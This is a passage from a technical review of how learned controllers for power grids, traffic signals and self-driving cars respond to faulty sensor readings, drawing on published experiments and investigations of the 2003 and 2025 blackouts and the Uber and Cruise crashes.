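Training against the learned adversary extended survival under its attacks from under 4 hours to nearly 28, and it eliminated blackouts in the ten test scenarios without attacks. Training with random cuts helped much less and may even have made the agent more vulnerable to the learned adversary. This is good evidence that training can correct errors if it includes the right ones. However, the grid under attack still blacked out well before the end of the three days, and the test used the same learned adversary as the training.

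One of their examples shows how a failure spreads after a poor response. When the same line was lost, the retrained agent redistributed the load within one step. The original agent left another line overloaded. By the sixth step, half an hour after the cut, several more lines were in trouble, and a blackout soon followed. Nobody has reported an experiment that tests the three-line example by using false readings to hide the loss of spare capacity and then cutting a line. Most tests on L2RPN have either falsified readings or cut lines, but not both.

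Longer tests would also help, since a hidden weakness may not show for weeks. *RL2Grid* (2025), a newer benchmark, covers a month in five-minute steps and has versions with explicit safety constraints.

### Stopping a cascade that has begun

Some researchers train the policy to handle cascading failures. In *Mitigating Multi-Stage Cascading Failure by Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu and Liu (2019) simulated disasters that strike a 118-bus grid up to three times. After each strike, overloaded lines trip until the grid settles or collapses. Between strikes, the policy chooses how heavily the lines may be loaded, and an optimisation program adjusts generation and disconnects customers to keep within those limits.

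Their log of one failed run shows that a cascade can seem to be dying out before it grows. After the second strike, 4 lines were overloaded. As these tripped and the power shifted to other routes, the number of overloaded lines went to 2, 2, 3, 10 and 20, and then the calculation found no workable state.

The grid survived all the strikes in 74.5% of 400 episodes with a small neural network and in 77.25% with a deeper one. Zhu and Liu give no figure for the same grid without a learned policy, so these numbers don't show how much the learning contributed.

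In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation*, Meng, Xu and Zhu (2025) trained a policy to set the output of every generator and tested it over 1,000 episodes against three rules that involve no learning.

| Method | Survived, 14-bus grid | Survived, 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Random output | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| All generators at maximum | 93.3% | 8.4% |
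| All generators at half of maximum | 85.6% | 97.0% |

On the larger grid, the learned policy beat the fixed rule "run everything at half power" by 8 episodes in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Meng and colleagues say that most of the policy's actions were similar because the states it received differed so little. It may have learned one good setting for each grid and hardly responded to the damage. That would still be useful, because the best of the three fixed rules on one grid was the worst on the other. But a policy that barely uses its readings can't show how a wrong reading would affect a cascade, and neither study tested false readings.

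Verzi, Guttromson and Sorensen (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Solutions for a Stable Grid Recovery* that once a grid is far outside the limits engineers studied in advance, its remaining safety margin is largely unknown, which also makes its condition hard for people to judge. They trained policies to bring a simulated grid back through a series of secure states, but so far the policies control only three quantities.

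### The blackouts of 2003 and 2025

Before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, operators had a wrong picture of their grid. According to the final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, failed at 14:14 and its operators didn't notice. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of its high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rated load. The regional coordinator could not make up for the failed alarms, because its state estimator was down or giving bad results for most of the afternoon. The estimator had been using data that left out a line failure. A technician fixed this but forgot to switch the estimator's automatic runs back on.

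Just before 16:06 a fourth line tripped, this time from overload, and within about eight minutes the cascade had cut power to some 50 million people. The task force judged that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line tripped could have prevented the cascade.

The first fault had other causes, but the bad information left the operators unaware that they were losing spare capacity, as in the three-line example, and the grid then failed at the next event. An hour passed between the loss of the first line and the fourth, enough time for a controller that acts every five minutes to make 12 decisions. A learned controller might have done better than the operators, since much of the raw data still reached the control room and only the alarms were silent. If it had relied on the coordinator's state estimates, though, it would have been as badly informed as everyone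 else. After the blackout, a US laboratory led an effort to install precise measuring devices across the grid, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 developed far faster. The expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, described the sequence in its factual report that October. Voltages rose, and generators disconnected to protect themselves. This removed equipment that had been holding voltages down, so they rose further and more generators disconnected. The first large loss of generation in the final sequence came at 12:32:57. The AC lines to France opened at 12:33:21, and three seconds later the grids of both countries had collapsed.

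The whole sequence took 27 seconds, less than a tenth of one step in the L2RPN simulator. The Jiangsu prototype could calculate a correction in 20 milliseconds, but it received new data only every five minutes, so it would most likely not have acted before the sequence ended. Only automatic equipment that reads its own sensors can respond in time to such a cascade, and a controller on a slower cycle must have left enough margin beforehand. A wrong measurement does its damage in that earlier period, while the grid still appears normal.

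Investigators have attributed neither blackout to a learned controller. If such controllers spread, they could still make it harder for people to know the actual state of the grid. RAND's researchers ran thousands of simulations in which a growing number of grid operators used AI. Overall performance began to decline because operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, which operators without it struggled to understand.

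## Traffic signals: does a failed detector lead to wider congestion?

Learned signal controllers, like learned grid controllers, have so far worked mainly in simulators. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) calls them "largely undeployed" in real cities, although the work it cites for this dates from 2022 and 2023. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, March 2026) still lists problems that engineers must solve before such controllers are ready for use on real streets. Neither group counted installations, so they may have missed a few trials.

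Real junctions mostly use methods older than deep reinforcement learning. Fixed-time control repeats a set plan and needs no detectors. Actuated control, which Kwesiga and colleagues describe as the prevailing practice, follows simple rules that extend or end a green light when detectors register vehicles. Adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS adjust the timings of many signals using detector data and a traffic model. A failed detector can therefore cause wrong signal timings even at a junction that doesn't use a neural network.

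Every ten seconds or so, a learned controller typically chooses the next phase, a set of traffic movements that can safely have a green light together. It earns no reward for giving a green light to a street that appears empty, so a detector stuck at zero can leave drivers waiting at a red light.

### How a hidden queue blocks the next junction

Spillback occurs when a queue grows back into the upstream junction and blocks it. Suppose a side street receives 10 vehicles a minute and has room for 25 between its signal and the upstream junction. If its detector sticks at zero and the policy keeps the signal red, the street fills in two and a half minutes. The next vehicle stops inside the upstream junction and also blocks drivers who aren't heading for the side street.

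The fault now affects an upstream junction whose own detectors all work. The controller there counts its queues correctly and gives them green lights, but vehicles bound for the full street cannot move. If training never included a blocked exit, the policy may keep giving those vehicles a green light while other queues grow. Those queues can then block more junctions.

A maximum red time limits the damage if the green that follows is long enough. Suppose one vehicle leaves every two seconds during green, and the signal must serve every street after at most two minutes of red. The hidden queue is 20 vehicles long when the light changes. A ten-second green releases five, and the street still fills three minutes after the fault began, only half a minute later than without the rule. The green must last at least half as long as the red, or 60 seconds here, to release vehicles as fast as they arrive.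 In each three-minute cycle, 30 vehicles then arrive and 30 leave, and the queue never exceeds 20.

A maximum green time for each phase does not guarantee the side street a green, because a policy that may choose phases in any order can keep switching among busy streets. A fixed order of phases does guarantee the side street a turn, but it wastes green time on streets that really are empty.

### One junction with failing detectors

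Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, ran an early test on one simulated four-way junction, with morning traffic based on detector data from a real junction. For each of four phases, the policy received the length of the longest queue in any of the phase's lanes and the time since the phase was last green. The time comes from the signal's own clock, so a broken detector cannot make it wrong.

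With working detectors, the average travel time was 202 seconds under the reinforcement learning controller, 300 seconds under an actuated controller and 341 seconds under fixed timings. The actuated controller used the simulator's default settings, and tuning it might have shortened its travel time.

Rodrigues and Azevedo then made detectors fail in bursts and report a queue of zero. At each time step, a working detector had a 1% chance of failing and a failed one had a 5% chance of recovering, so failures lasted 20 steps on average and each detector was out about a sixth of the time. In a second version, both chances were a tenth as large, so detectors were out for the same share of the time but each failure lasted ten times as long. In a third, one input read zero for two hours. Failures affected either single lanes or all the data for a phase. If each phase fails independently a sixth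 of the time, the controller lacks data for at least one of the four phases about half the time.

The policies in the table were trained on the same kinds of failure. Some were also trained with dropout, which switches off random units inside the neural network to encourage it to base its decisions on several combinations of inputs. This differs from the sensor dropout described earlier, which switches off sensor channels.

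| Average travel time (seconds) | No dropout | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | – | 202 |
| Single lanes, short failures | 315 | 222 |
| Single lanes, long failures | 259 | 233 |
| One lane for two hours | 223 | 215 |
| Whole phases, short failures | 355 | 286 |
| Whole phases, long failures | 437 | 281 |
| One phase for two hours | 241 | 234 |

Losing the readings from a whole phase did more harm than losing those from single lanes because the policy measured queues by phase. If one lane reads zero but its neighbour in the same phase has eight vehicles waiting, the policy still receives a queue of eight for the phase. When every lane in the phase reads zero, the policy's only sign that vehicles may be waiting is the time since the last green light.

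Longer failures did not always increase travel time. Without dropout, they raised it from 355 to 437 seconds when data for whole phases disappeared, but lowered it from 315 to 259 seconds when data for single lanes did. Rodrigues and Azevedo do not explain this. Short failures switch on and off ten times as often, which may disrupt a policy that still has usable data from neighbouring lanes, whereas a long failure of a whole phase lets an undetected queue build up. With dropout, the difference between 286 and 281 seconds is well within the variation between runs.

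Rodrigues and Azevedo conclude that their approach still beats an actuated controller with perfect detectors. Every policy with dropout beat it, but three of the six without dropout took longer than the controller's 300 seconds.

### Detector failures on ten road networks

In *Sim2Signal* (September 2026), Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues published a much larger comparison. They trained policies in one traffic simulator and tested them in another, which stood in for the real road. The ten road networks have between 1 and 16 signals each and come from Tempe and Bullhead City in the United States, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. The 33 test settings alter the sensor readings, the delay before a signal change, the permitted order of phases, the behaviour of vehicles, or the goal by which the city judges the controller. They tried 18 methods for reducing the resulting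 losses on two kinds of learned controller. Before they introduced any problem, average travel times in the two simulators differed by at most 19 seconds.

In the failure tests, each lane's detector had a fixed chance of reporting zero for the whole simulated hour. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which a quarter reported no data, so a 20% failure rate is realistic, while rates of 50% and 70% are stress tests. The table gives average travel times in seconds for a deep Q-learning controller with no added protection. The last column shows a fixed plan with 30-second phases, which detector failures cannot affect.

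| Network (signals) | No failures | 5% | 20% | 50% | 70% | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe (1) | 151 | 154 | 154 | 155 | 370 | 198 |
| Tempe (16) | 82 | 86 | 90 | 324 | 421 | 133 |
| Bullhead City (1) | 127 | 168 | 168 | 2,499 | 2,499 | 183 |
| Bullhead City (3) | 145 | 177 | 458 | 543 | 1,862 | 194 |
| Cologne (1) | 55 | 103 | 103 | 102 | 93 | 114 |
| Cologne (3) | 71 | 144 | 82 | 82 | 797 | 169 |
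| Ingolstadt (1) | 36 | 37 | 37 | 38 | 158 | 54 |
| Ingolstadt (7) | 83 | 102 | 109 | 750 | 850 | 107 |
| Hangzhou (1) | 114 | 400 | 400 | 680 | 698 | 277 |
| Hangzhou (16) | 359 | 398 | 450 | 825 | 983 | 559 |

The single junction in Tempe barely changed until more than half of its detectors were likely to fail. In Bullhead City, the 50% test almost stopped traffic at the junction, with only 53 vehicles completing their trips in the hour, compared with 1,348 in the 5% test. Detector failure had the smallest median effect of any sensor problem in the benchmark, but the median hides the Bullhead City result.

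Each number comes from a single run, and which detectors fail can matter more than how many. The three-signal network in Cologne did worse with 5% of detectors failed than with 20% or 50%. To decide which detectors to repair first, a city engineer would need many runs with different detectors broken.

The learned controller was faster than the fixed plan on nine of the ten networks at a 5% failure rate, on seven at 20%, on four at 50% and on one at 70%. These counts suggest that a city could keep a learned controller through a few failures and switch to a fixed plan when many detectors are out. But the single junction in Hangzhou was already slower than its fixed plan at 5%, so one threshold for switching would not suit every junction.

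In these runs, the controller also operated without some of the rules that real signals follow. Al Rafi and colleagues introduced each problem separately and tested limits on green time and phase order in other settings. A fixed phase order might have prevented the near-standstill in Bullhead City by regularly giving a green light to lanes the controller couldn't see.

Some of the recorded queue lengths are misleading. In one set of protected runs in Bullhead City, vehicles took 735 seconds on average, yet the average recorded queue rounds to zero. This is most likely because the simulator measured queues through the failed detectors. A control-room display that relied on the same detectors would show an empty junction while drivers waited for minutes.

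### Estimating the queue or ignoring the fault

Al Rafi and colleagues tested six ways to protect a controller against bad readings. One trains the controller on randomly corrupted readings. Four turn the readings into an internal description that should stay the same when the readings are corrupted. The sixth, called reconstruction, trains a network to estimate the correct readings and gives those estimates to the controller.

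All six made the Tempe junction slower at every failure rate. At a 50% failure rate, the protected controllers took between 233 and 485 seconds, while the unprotected one took 155. At 70%, they took between 815 and 1,213 seconds, while the unprotected one took 370. The protected versions did worse even though the scoring favoured them by averaging their five best evaluations. In Bullhead City, all six helped at 50%, but the best still took 284 seconds, about 100 more than the fixed plan.

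Across all the sensor problems, including noise and a shorter detection range, reconstruction left the smallest median loss. Estimating a missing reading can help more than learning to ignore the detector. Suppose a failed detector hides a side street where sometimes 2 and sometimes 18 vehicles are waiting. A policy that ignores the detector may give 20 seconds of green in both cases. At two seconds per vehicle, this is 16 seconds too long for the short queue and 16 seconds too short for the long one. But if 10 vehicles arrive each minute, 2 are waiting after 12 seconds of red and 18 after 108, so the controller can estimate the queue from the time since the last green.

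Reconstruction needs some remaining data to work from, and detector failure can remove too much of it. At the 70% rate in Tempe, reconstruction was the slowest of the six methods. Training with random corruptions, which teaches the controller to tolerate faults, can also work very well. When the detectors at the Bullhead junction covered only the last 10 metres before the signal, the unprotected controller took 2,491 seconds, compared with 144 seconds with this training and 130 with reconstruction.

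The clearest evidence for estimation comes from a different problem, the delay between a controller's request and the change of the light, which had the highest median loss of any problem in the benchmark. The controllers made a decision every 10 seconds, and the delay lasted 20 to 60 seconds. With a 60-second delay, a controller that detects six waiting vehicles can request green six times before the first request takes effect, giving 60 seconds of green to a queue that needed about 12, not counting later arrivals. Late sensor readings would cause similar trouble, because in both cases the queue changes between the sensor's measurement and the light's response.

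Two methods, Delayed-Q and PRLight, predict what the traffic will look like when the light changes and choose the action for that moment. They removed most of the loss, although they assumed a 20-second delay even when the true delay was 60 seconds. A third method trained under the same delay but chose actions from the current readings. It removed much less of the loss, so training under the delay was not enough without predicting the traffic.

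Estimation is not the better choice for every problem. When vehicles accelerated or braked differently from those in training, estimating the new behaviour worked about as well as training on a wide range of behaviours. When some phase changes were forbidden in the test environment, randomised training combined with a shield that blocked requests for those changes worked best.

### Pressure and missed vehicles

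Some controllers calculate pressure, which is the queue in front of a signal minus the queue on the road beyond it. The MaxPressure rule, which involves no learning, gives green to the phase with the highest pressure. If 12 vehicles are waiting and 20 stand on the road ahead, the pressure is −8, so the rule will usually give green to another phase. This helps prevent spillback when the detectors work.

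A detector stuck at zero can cause two errors in this calculation. If it covers the waiting vehicles, the pressure appears too low and those vehicles may never get a green light. If it covers the road ahead, the same movement appears to have a pressure of +12 instead of −8, and the signal may send more vehicles into a street that is already full.

Detectors that miss only some vehicles can be less harmful. If every detector misses 20% of vehicles, every pressure shrinks by 20%, so the ranking of the phases stays the same and the rule makes the same choices, apart from random variation. Unequal errors can change the ranking. Suppose two phases have 10 and 7 vehicles waiting and clear roads ahead. If the first phase's detectors miss 40% of vehicles, they report 6, and the rule serves the shorter queue first. A test that lowers every count by the same percentage would not reveal this weakness.

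In the tests by Al Rafi and colleagues, MaxPressure handled a few dead detectors worse than the learned controller did. At a 5% failure rate, it beat the fixed plan on only four of the ten networks, while the learned controller beat it on nine. On the three-signal network in Cologne, MaxPressure's average travel time rose from about 70 seconds to 1,257. On the seven-signal network in Ingolstadt, however, its average travel time at a 50% failure rate was 107 seconds, compared with 750 for the learned controller. These results don't show that a simple rule copes better with missing data than a neural network does.

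### Blocked lanes, new traffic patterns and false vehicles

A crash that blocks a lane changes the road, so detectors that are working correctly report a situation unfamiliar to the signal controller. Nguyen and colleagues built a simulator called T-REX to study such incidents on networks with 3 to 21 signals. Simulated drivers slow down near the blockage, change lanes and sometimes choose another route. The researchers placed two random incidents in each simulated hour and compared four learned methods with simpler rules.

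| Average travel time (seconds) | Cologne, 3 signals: normal | With incidents | Ingolstadt, 21 signals: normal | With incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 76 | 117 | 295 | 309 |
| Independent deep Q-learning | 92 | 150 | 243 | 263 |
| MPLight: learned, uses pressure | 111 | 179 | 285 | 307 |
| FMA2C: learned, regional managers guide local controllers | 88 | 127 | 253 | 282 |

The learned methods' results depended heavily on the road network. In Cologne, the fixed plan beat all of them with and without incidents, and MPLight took about a minute longer than the fixed plan when lanes were blocked. On the larger Ingolstadt network, independent controllers did best in both conditions. These results come from the best stretches of each method's training, so a finished controller could do worse.

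Nguyen and colleagues also found that training on incidents improved a controller's later performance during incidents only if the controller received information about them. A detector produces much the same readings for a long queue whether the cause is heavy traffic or a stopped lorry. But Rodrigues and Azevedo found that training on incidents helped a great deal at the single junction they studied. They used specific, repeated incidents, which are easier to learn than blockages at random places across a network.

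A policy copes better with changes in demand when it is trained on varied traffic. Kwesiga and colleagues trained one policy on a single traffic pattern and another on three, both for the same invented junction. On the pattern both had seen, the policies reduced average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement, compared with a well-tuned actuated controller. On the least familiar pattern, the policy trained on one pattern did worse than the actuated controller for eastbound traffic. The policy trained on three still did better than the controller for most movements, although delays were slightly longer for two left turns with 60 vehicles an hour.

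The usual reward is for minimising total delay, so a policy gains little from serving a movement with few vehicles, such as those left turns, even when detectors count the vehicles correctly. If a detector misses some of them, the movement has even less influence on the decision. A maximum red time would still limit how long these drivers wait.

Kwesiga and colleagues assume that the counts come from cameras or from vehicles that report their positions by radio. With radio reports, someone could invent vehicles as well as hide them. Security researchers have shown in simulation that sending false reports to signal controllers can lengthen real queues. An invented queue on a side street takes green time from the main road and does not shrink when the light turns green. A maximum green time limits the loss in each cycle, but the side street can receive that maximum again in the next one.

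### Congestion and collisions

A policy with a dead detector can give green to the wrong street and lengthen queues, but the signal still has protections against collisions. Its conflict monitor keeps two crossing streets from having green together, and the controller enforces minimum green times and the yellow and red intervals that let vehicles clear the junction. Kwesiga and colleagues build such rules into their simulation by removing every forbidden phase from the policy's choices.

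Congestion can still be dangerous, because a queue can reach the exit lane of a motorway, where drivers arrive at high speed, or hold up an ambulance. Traffic simulators capture little of this danger, so a low simulated travel time is no evidence that a controller is safe. According to Al Rafi and colleagues, vehicles in the SUMO simulator make emergency stops where real ones might crash, so the researchers count near-collisions. A near-collision is a case where a vehicle would hit the one ahead within 1.5 seconds if neither changed speed. This count includes rear-end conflicts but not conflicts between vehicles that cross or merge.

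### Spread across a network

A simulation of one junction cannot show a queue spilling back into another. If the queue outgrows the simulated road, the remaining vehicles wait outside the model, where they cannot block other traffic. The results of Rodrigues and Azevedo therefore measure the local delay from a failed detector, but not any congestion it causes on upstream streets.

The benchmark's larger networks can include this effect, but the results do not show that it is common. In the 50% failure test, travel time in Tempe and Ingolstadt grew by a larger factor on the larger network than at the single junction, while the reverse was true in Bullhead City, Cologne and Hangzhou. Al Rafi and colleagues found that losses tracked existing congestion more closely than the number of signals. This fits the side-street example, since a short fault is enough to make a nearly full street block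 the junction behind it.

These averages still don't show whether one delay spread or many arose locally, because detectors failed all over the network at once. A direct test would disable one detector and measure the extra delay at neighbouring junctions whose detectors still work. It would then repeat the run with longer streets or lighter traffic, which should postpone or prevent spillback, where a queue grows from one junction into the next. T-REX already models rerouting and spillback, but Nguyen and colleagues used it to simulate blocked lanes, not failed detectors.

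## Driving: does a misread scene lead to a worse decision?

A car that misjudges what is ahead may have only a second or two to correct itself before a collision, whereas a badly timed traffic signal delays drivers by a few minutes and the next green light can clear the queue. In both crashes reconstructed below, a wrong reading of the scene led to a worse decision, although neither investigation attributed the crash to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Experiments on policies trained this way mostly supply correct observations, so they test driving skill more than tolerance of sensor errors.

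### Where developers use reinforcement learning

A self-driving car usually divides its work among several programs. Perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Other software predicts where those objects will go, and a planner chooses the car's path and speed. Published work on reinforcement learning for driving deals mainly with the planner.

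Deep reinforcement learning can improve a planner that has already learned from human driving. Lu, Fu and colleagues did this at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). Their policy receives the output of the car's perception system, and they note that engineers could add a rule-based fallback layer to the policy.

The other main use is self-play, in which a policy learns in simulated traffic made up of copies of itself. The traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, so training gets harder without anyone designing new scenarios (*TerraZero*, 2026). The largest published example is Gigaflow, a simulator built by Apple researchers. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and left out most of the perception software. PlusAI uses self-play to prepare its self-driving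 trucks for dangerous interactions that a driver might not meet in years, according to its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia trained policies on a map of their city. They hope to run one on a real car there, but judge the current collision rates too high. A planner can also learn directly from images, without a separate list of objects. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) combines images with self-play, but its method builds on DAgger instead of reinforcement learning.

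### How a delay becomes a collision

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 15²/(2 × 6), or about 19 metres, to stop. A pedestrian stands in its path 40 metres ahead. Until the software recognises the pedestrian, the car keeps its speed and covers 1.5 metres every tenth of a second.

| Delay before braking | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | Stops 21 m short |
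| 1.0 s | 25 m | Stops 6 m short |
| 1.4 s | 19 m | Stops just short |
| 1.5 s | 17.5 m | Hits at 3.9 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 10 m | Hits at 10.2 m/s |
| 2.5 s | 2.5 m | Hits at 14.0 m/s |

A delay of up to 1.4 seconds has no lasting effect. A delay of 1.5 seconds causes a collision, and after a delay of 2 seconds the car hits at more than two-thirds of its original speed. If the car makes ten decisions a second, it can lose at most 14 of them to a bad reading and still stop in time. At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 33 metres, and the car can lose only three decisions.

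Unlike an imitator's mistakes, this error doesn't compound. The braking decision is correct as soon as the pedestrian appears in the observation, but by then the car has used up the distance it needed to brake. Similarly, the three-line grid used up the capacity it needed for the next fault because its meters read low.

A series of short errors can have the same effect as a long one if the software restarts its timer after each. Suppose a planner, to avoid false alarms, brakes only after an object has kept the same label for one second. If the label changes every 0.8 seconds, the car never brakes, although its sensors detected something from the start.

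### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (20 m/s).

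| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet | No |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and driving along the next lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane | No |
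| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's lane | Yes |

The software used an object's label to predict how it would move. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would travel in the same direction as the car. It could label an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, so it could not label this pedestrian correctly.

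Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. A single position contains no information about movement. Someone crossing at 1.4 m/s is 3.5 metres, or about one lane, to the side of the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision. If the software treats this person as stationary, it will predict that the car can pass safely. Two or three earlier positions would reveal the sideways movement and the coming collision, whatever the label.

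With 2.5 seconds left, the car was about 49 metres away and needed about 32 metres to stop if braking at 6 m/s². With 1.5 seconds left, the planner prepared to steer around the apparently stationary object. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 24 metres away, and neither steering nor braking could avoid a collision.

Uber's software then held back any emergency response for one second, a delay its engineers had added to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. When that second ended, hard braking could no longer prevent the crash. The software wasn't programmed to brake hard just to reduce the impact speed, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, or 17 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before the crash would have reduced the impact speed to about 10 m/s, if the brakes had taken full effect at once.

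The Volvo came with an emergency braking system that used its own camera and radar and could have served as a separate check, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the test software was driving. The remaining protection was a human operator, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's weak safety practices.

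Software that labels objects from lidar and camera data generally contains trained networks, so these probably contributed to the changing labels. But the discarded history, the missing pedestrian label and the one-second delay were engineers' design decisions, and the NTSB did not trace the crash to reinforcement learning. Uber made extensive changes to the software afterwards, according to Fortune (2019). The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and removed the one-second delay.

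### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise described the software fault in the recall report it filed with the US road-safety regulator that November. The engineering firm Exponent published a fuller analysis in January 2024 with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Their accounts give this sequence:

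1. The taxi braked hard but still hit the woman, and she ended up under the car.
2. Its collision-detection software classified the impact as a collision from the side.
3. The taxi stopped. After a side collision of this kind, its programmed response was to pull over, out of the way of traffic.
4. A side camera still had the woman's legs in view. The perception software detected them briefly but did not track them, so the planner had no record of a person there.
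5. The taxi moved off to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to about 7 miles per hour.
6. It stopped when the software registered an imbalance in the speeds of its wheels, which it treated as a fault in the car.

The pull-over was a safety measure, because a car that leaves the traffic lane after a minor scrape is less likely to cause a second crash. The same manoeuvre does severe harm when someone is under the car. The taxi carried out step 5 as designed, but based on a wrong reading of the situation.

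A fallback can account for uncertainty about whether someone is under the car. Suppose that a stationary car in the lane causes 1 unit of harm on average and that driving with a person underneath causes 1,000. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. Software that settles on one interpretation of the impact cannot make this comparison. Cruise changed its software so that the taxi would stay where it was after such a collision.

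The recall concerned the part of the software that detects and classifies collisions. Neither Cruise nor Exponent attributed the crash to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Like the Tempe crash, it is therefore evidence about how a wrong state spreads through a driving system, whatever planner it uses.

### Imitation with and without reinforcement learning

Lu and colleagues compared several ways of training a planner on recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They cut the recordings into ten-second scenes and used a separate classifier to estimate how likely a collision or near miss was in each. Their combined method maximises

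expected total reward + λ × the average log-probability of the human driver's actions,

where λ sets how strongly the policy should imitate people. The second term gives clear guidance in common situations, for which there are many recordings. In rare ones the policy has to rely mainly on the reward, which penalises it for coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge.

The table gives the share of scenes in which the car hit something or left the road. All four policies were trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes, and each figure is an average over three training runs.

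| Training method | Hardest 1% of scenes | All scenes | Distance covered relative to the human driver, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recorded states | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed loop | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, adding reinforcement learning reduced failures by 38% compared with the better form of imitation. Across all scenes, closed-loop imitation did slightly better than adding reinforcement learning, but the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. Closed-loop imitation helps partly for the same reason DAgger does, because the policy practises in states that its own actions lead to.

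The combined policy also covered less distance, which gave it fewer chances to hit anything. Adding a small reward for progress made it drive further with little loss of safety.

Other road users in these tests repeated their recorded movements and did not react to the car. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of the closed-loop imitation policy by cause. In 15 of the combined policy's failures, a replayed road user ran into the car after it had departed from the recording, compared with 6 for the imitation policy. Real drivers would have avoided some of these collisions. The combined policy had fewer scrapes (8 against 16) and left the road less often (2 against 8), but it crashed 7 times after entering another lane wrongly, compared with none for the imitation policy.

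The discount factor may limit how early such a policy reacts. Lu and colleagues used 0.92, and their recordings contain 15 samples a second. If the policy also decides 15 times a second, a penalty two seconds ahead counts for about 8% of an immediate one. In the braking example, the car must start braking at least 1.25 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian, and a penalty that far ahead counts for about 21%.

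The tests included any mistakes the perception system made during recording, but Lu and colleagues do not describe deliberately adding sensor faults. Their result therefore supports the view that practice improves decisions in difficult traffic, but it does not show how the policy would respond if the perception system kept changing a pedestrian's label or position.

### Self-play at large scale

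Gigaflow uses PPO to train one network that controls every road user in simulated towns, with up to 150 in each town. Each road user has its own randomly chosen reward weights, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. When the network controls a road user, it receives only that user's reward weights and has to cope with neighbours whose intentions it can't observe. Training also adds some noise to each road user's own state and hides parts of the scene.

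A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres in over a trillion steps, so even a good policy gets into serious trouble often enough to learn from it. An event that happens once in 540,000 steps, as in the earlier example, would occur nearly two million times in a trillion steps. Gigaflow also discards up to 80% of its samples, those whose results were close to the algorithm's predictions, and trains on the rest.

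In a long simulation, the trained policy travelled more than 3 million kilometres on average between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The two figures are not comparable, because for the simulation they reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' movement, let the policy act more often and gave every driver reward weights that put safety first. Human drivers share the road with people to whom none of these changes apply.

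Tests with other kinds of traffic are more informative. On Waymax, which simulates scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes (0.42%). Its developers judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the rest involved simulated drivers who swerved into the car or scenes that began with a collision. On nuPlan, another benchmark based on recorded driving, the policy collided in 15 of 1,118 scenes. The developers considered nine of these collisions unavoidable because of sensor noise or faulty starting positions, such as a road user who appeared inside the car.

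Cusumano-Towner and colleagues take these results as evidence that the policy tolerates real observation noise, since both benchmarks contain hidden objects and missing or wrong traffic-light states. This is weaker evidence than a test with faulty sensors would give, because the benchmarks use the same recorded data to place the simulated traffic and to tell the policy where that traffic is. If the recording misplaced a van by a metre, the simulated van is also a metre off, and the policy is right to steer around the position it observes. With a real sensor fault, the van would not be at that position.

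### What the Tartu policies missed

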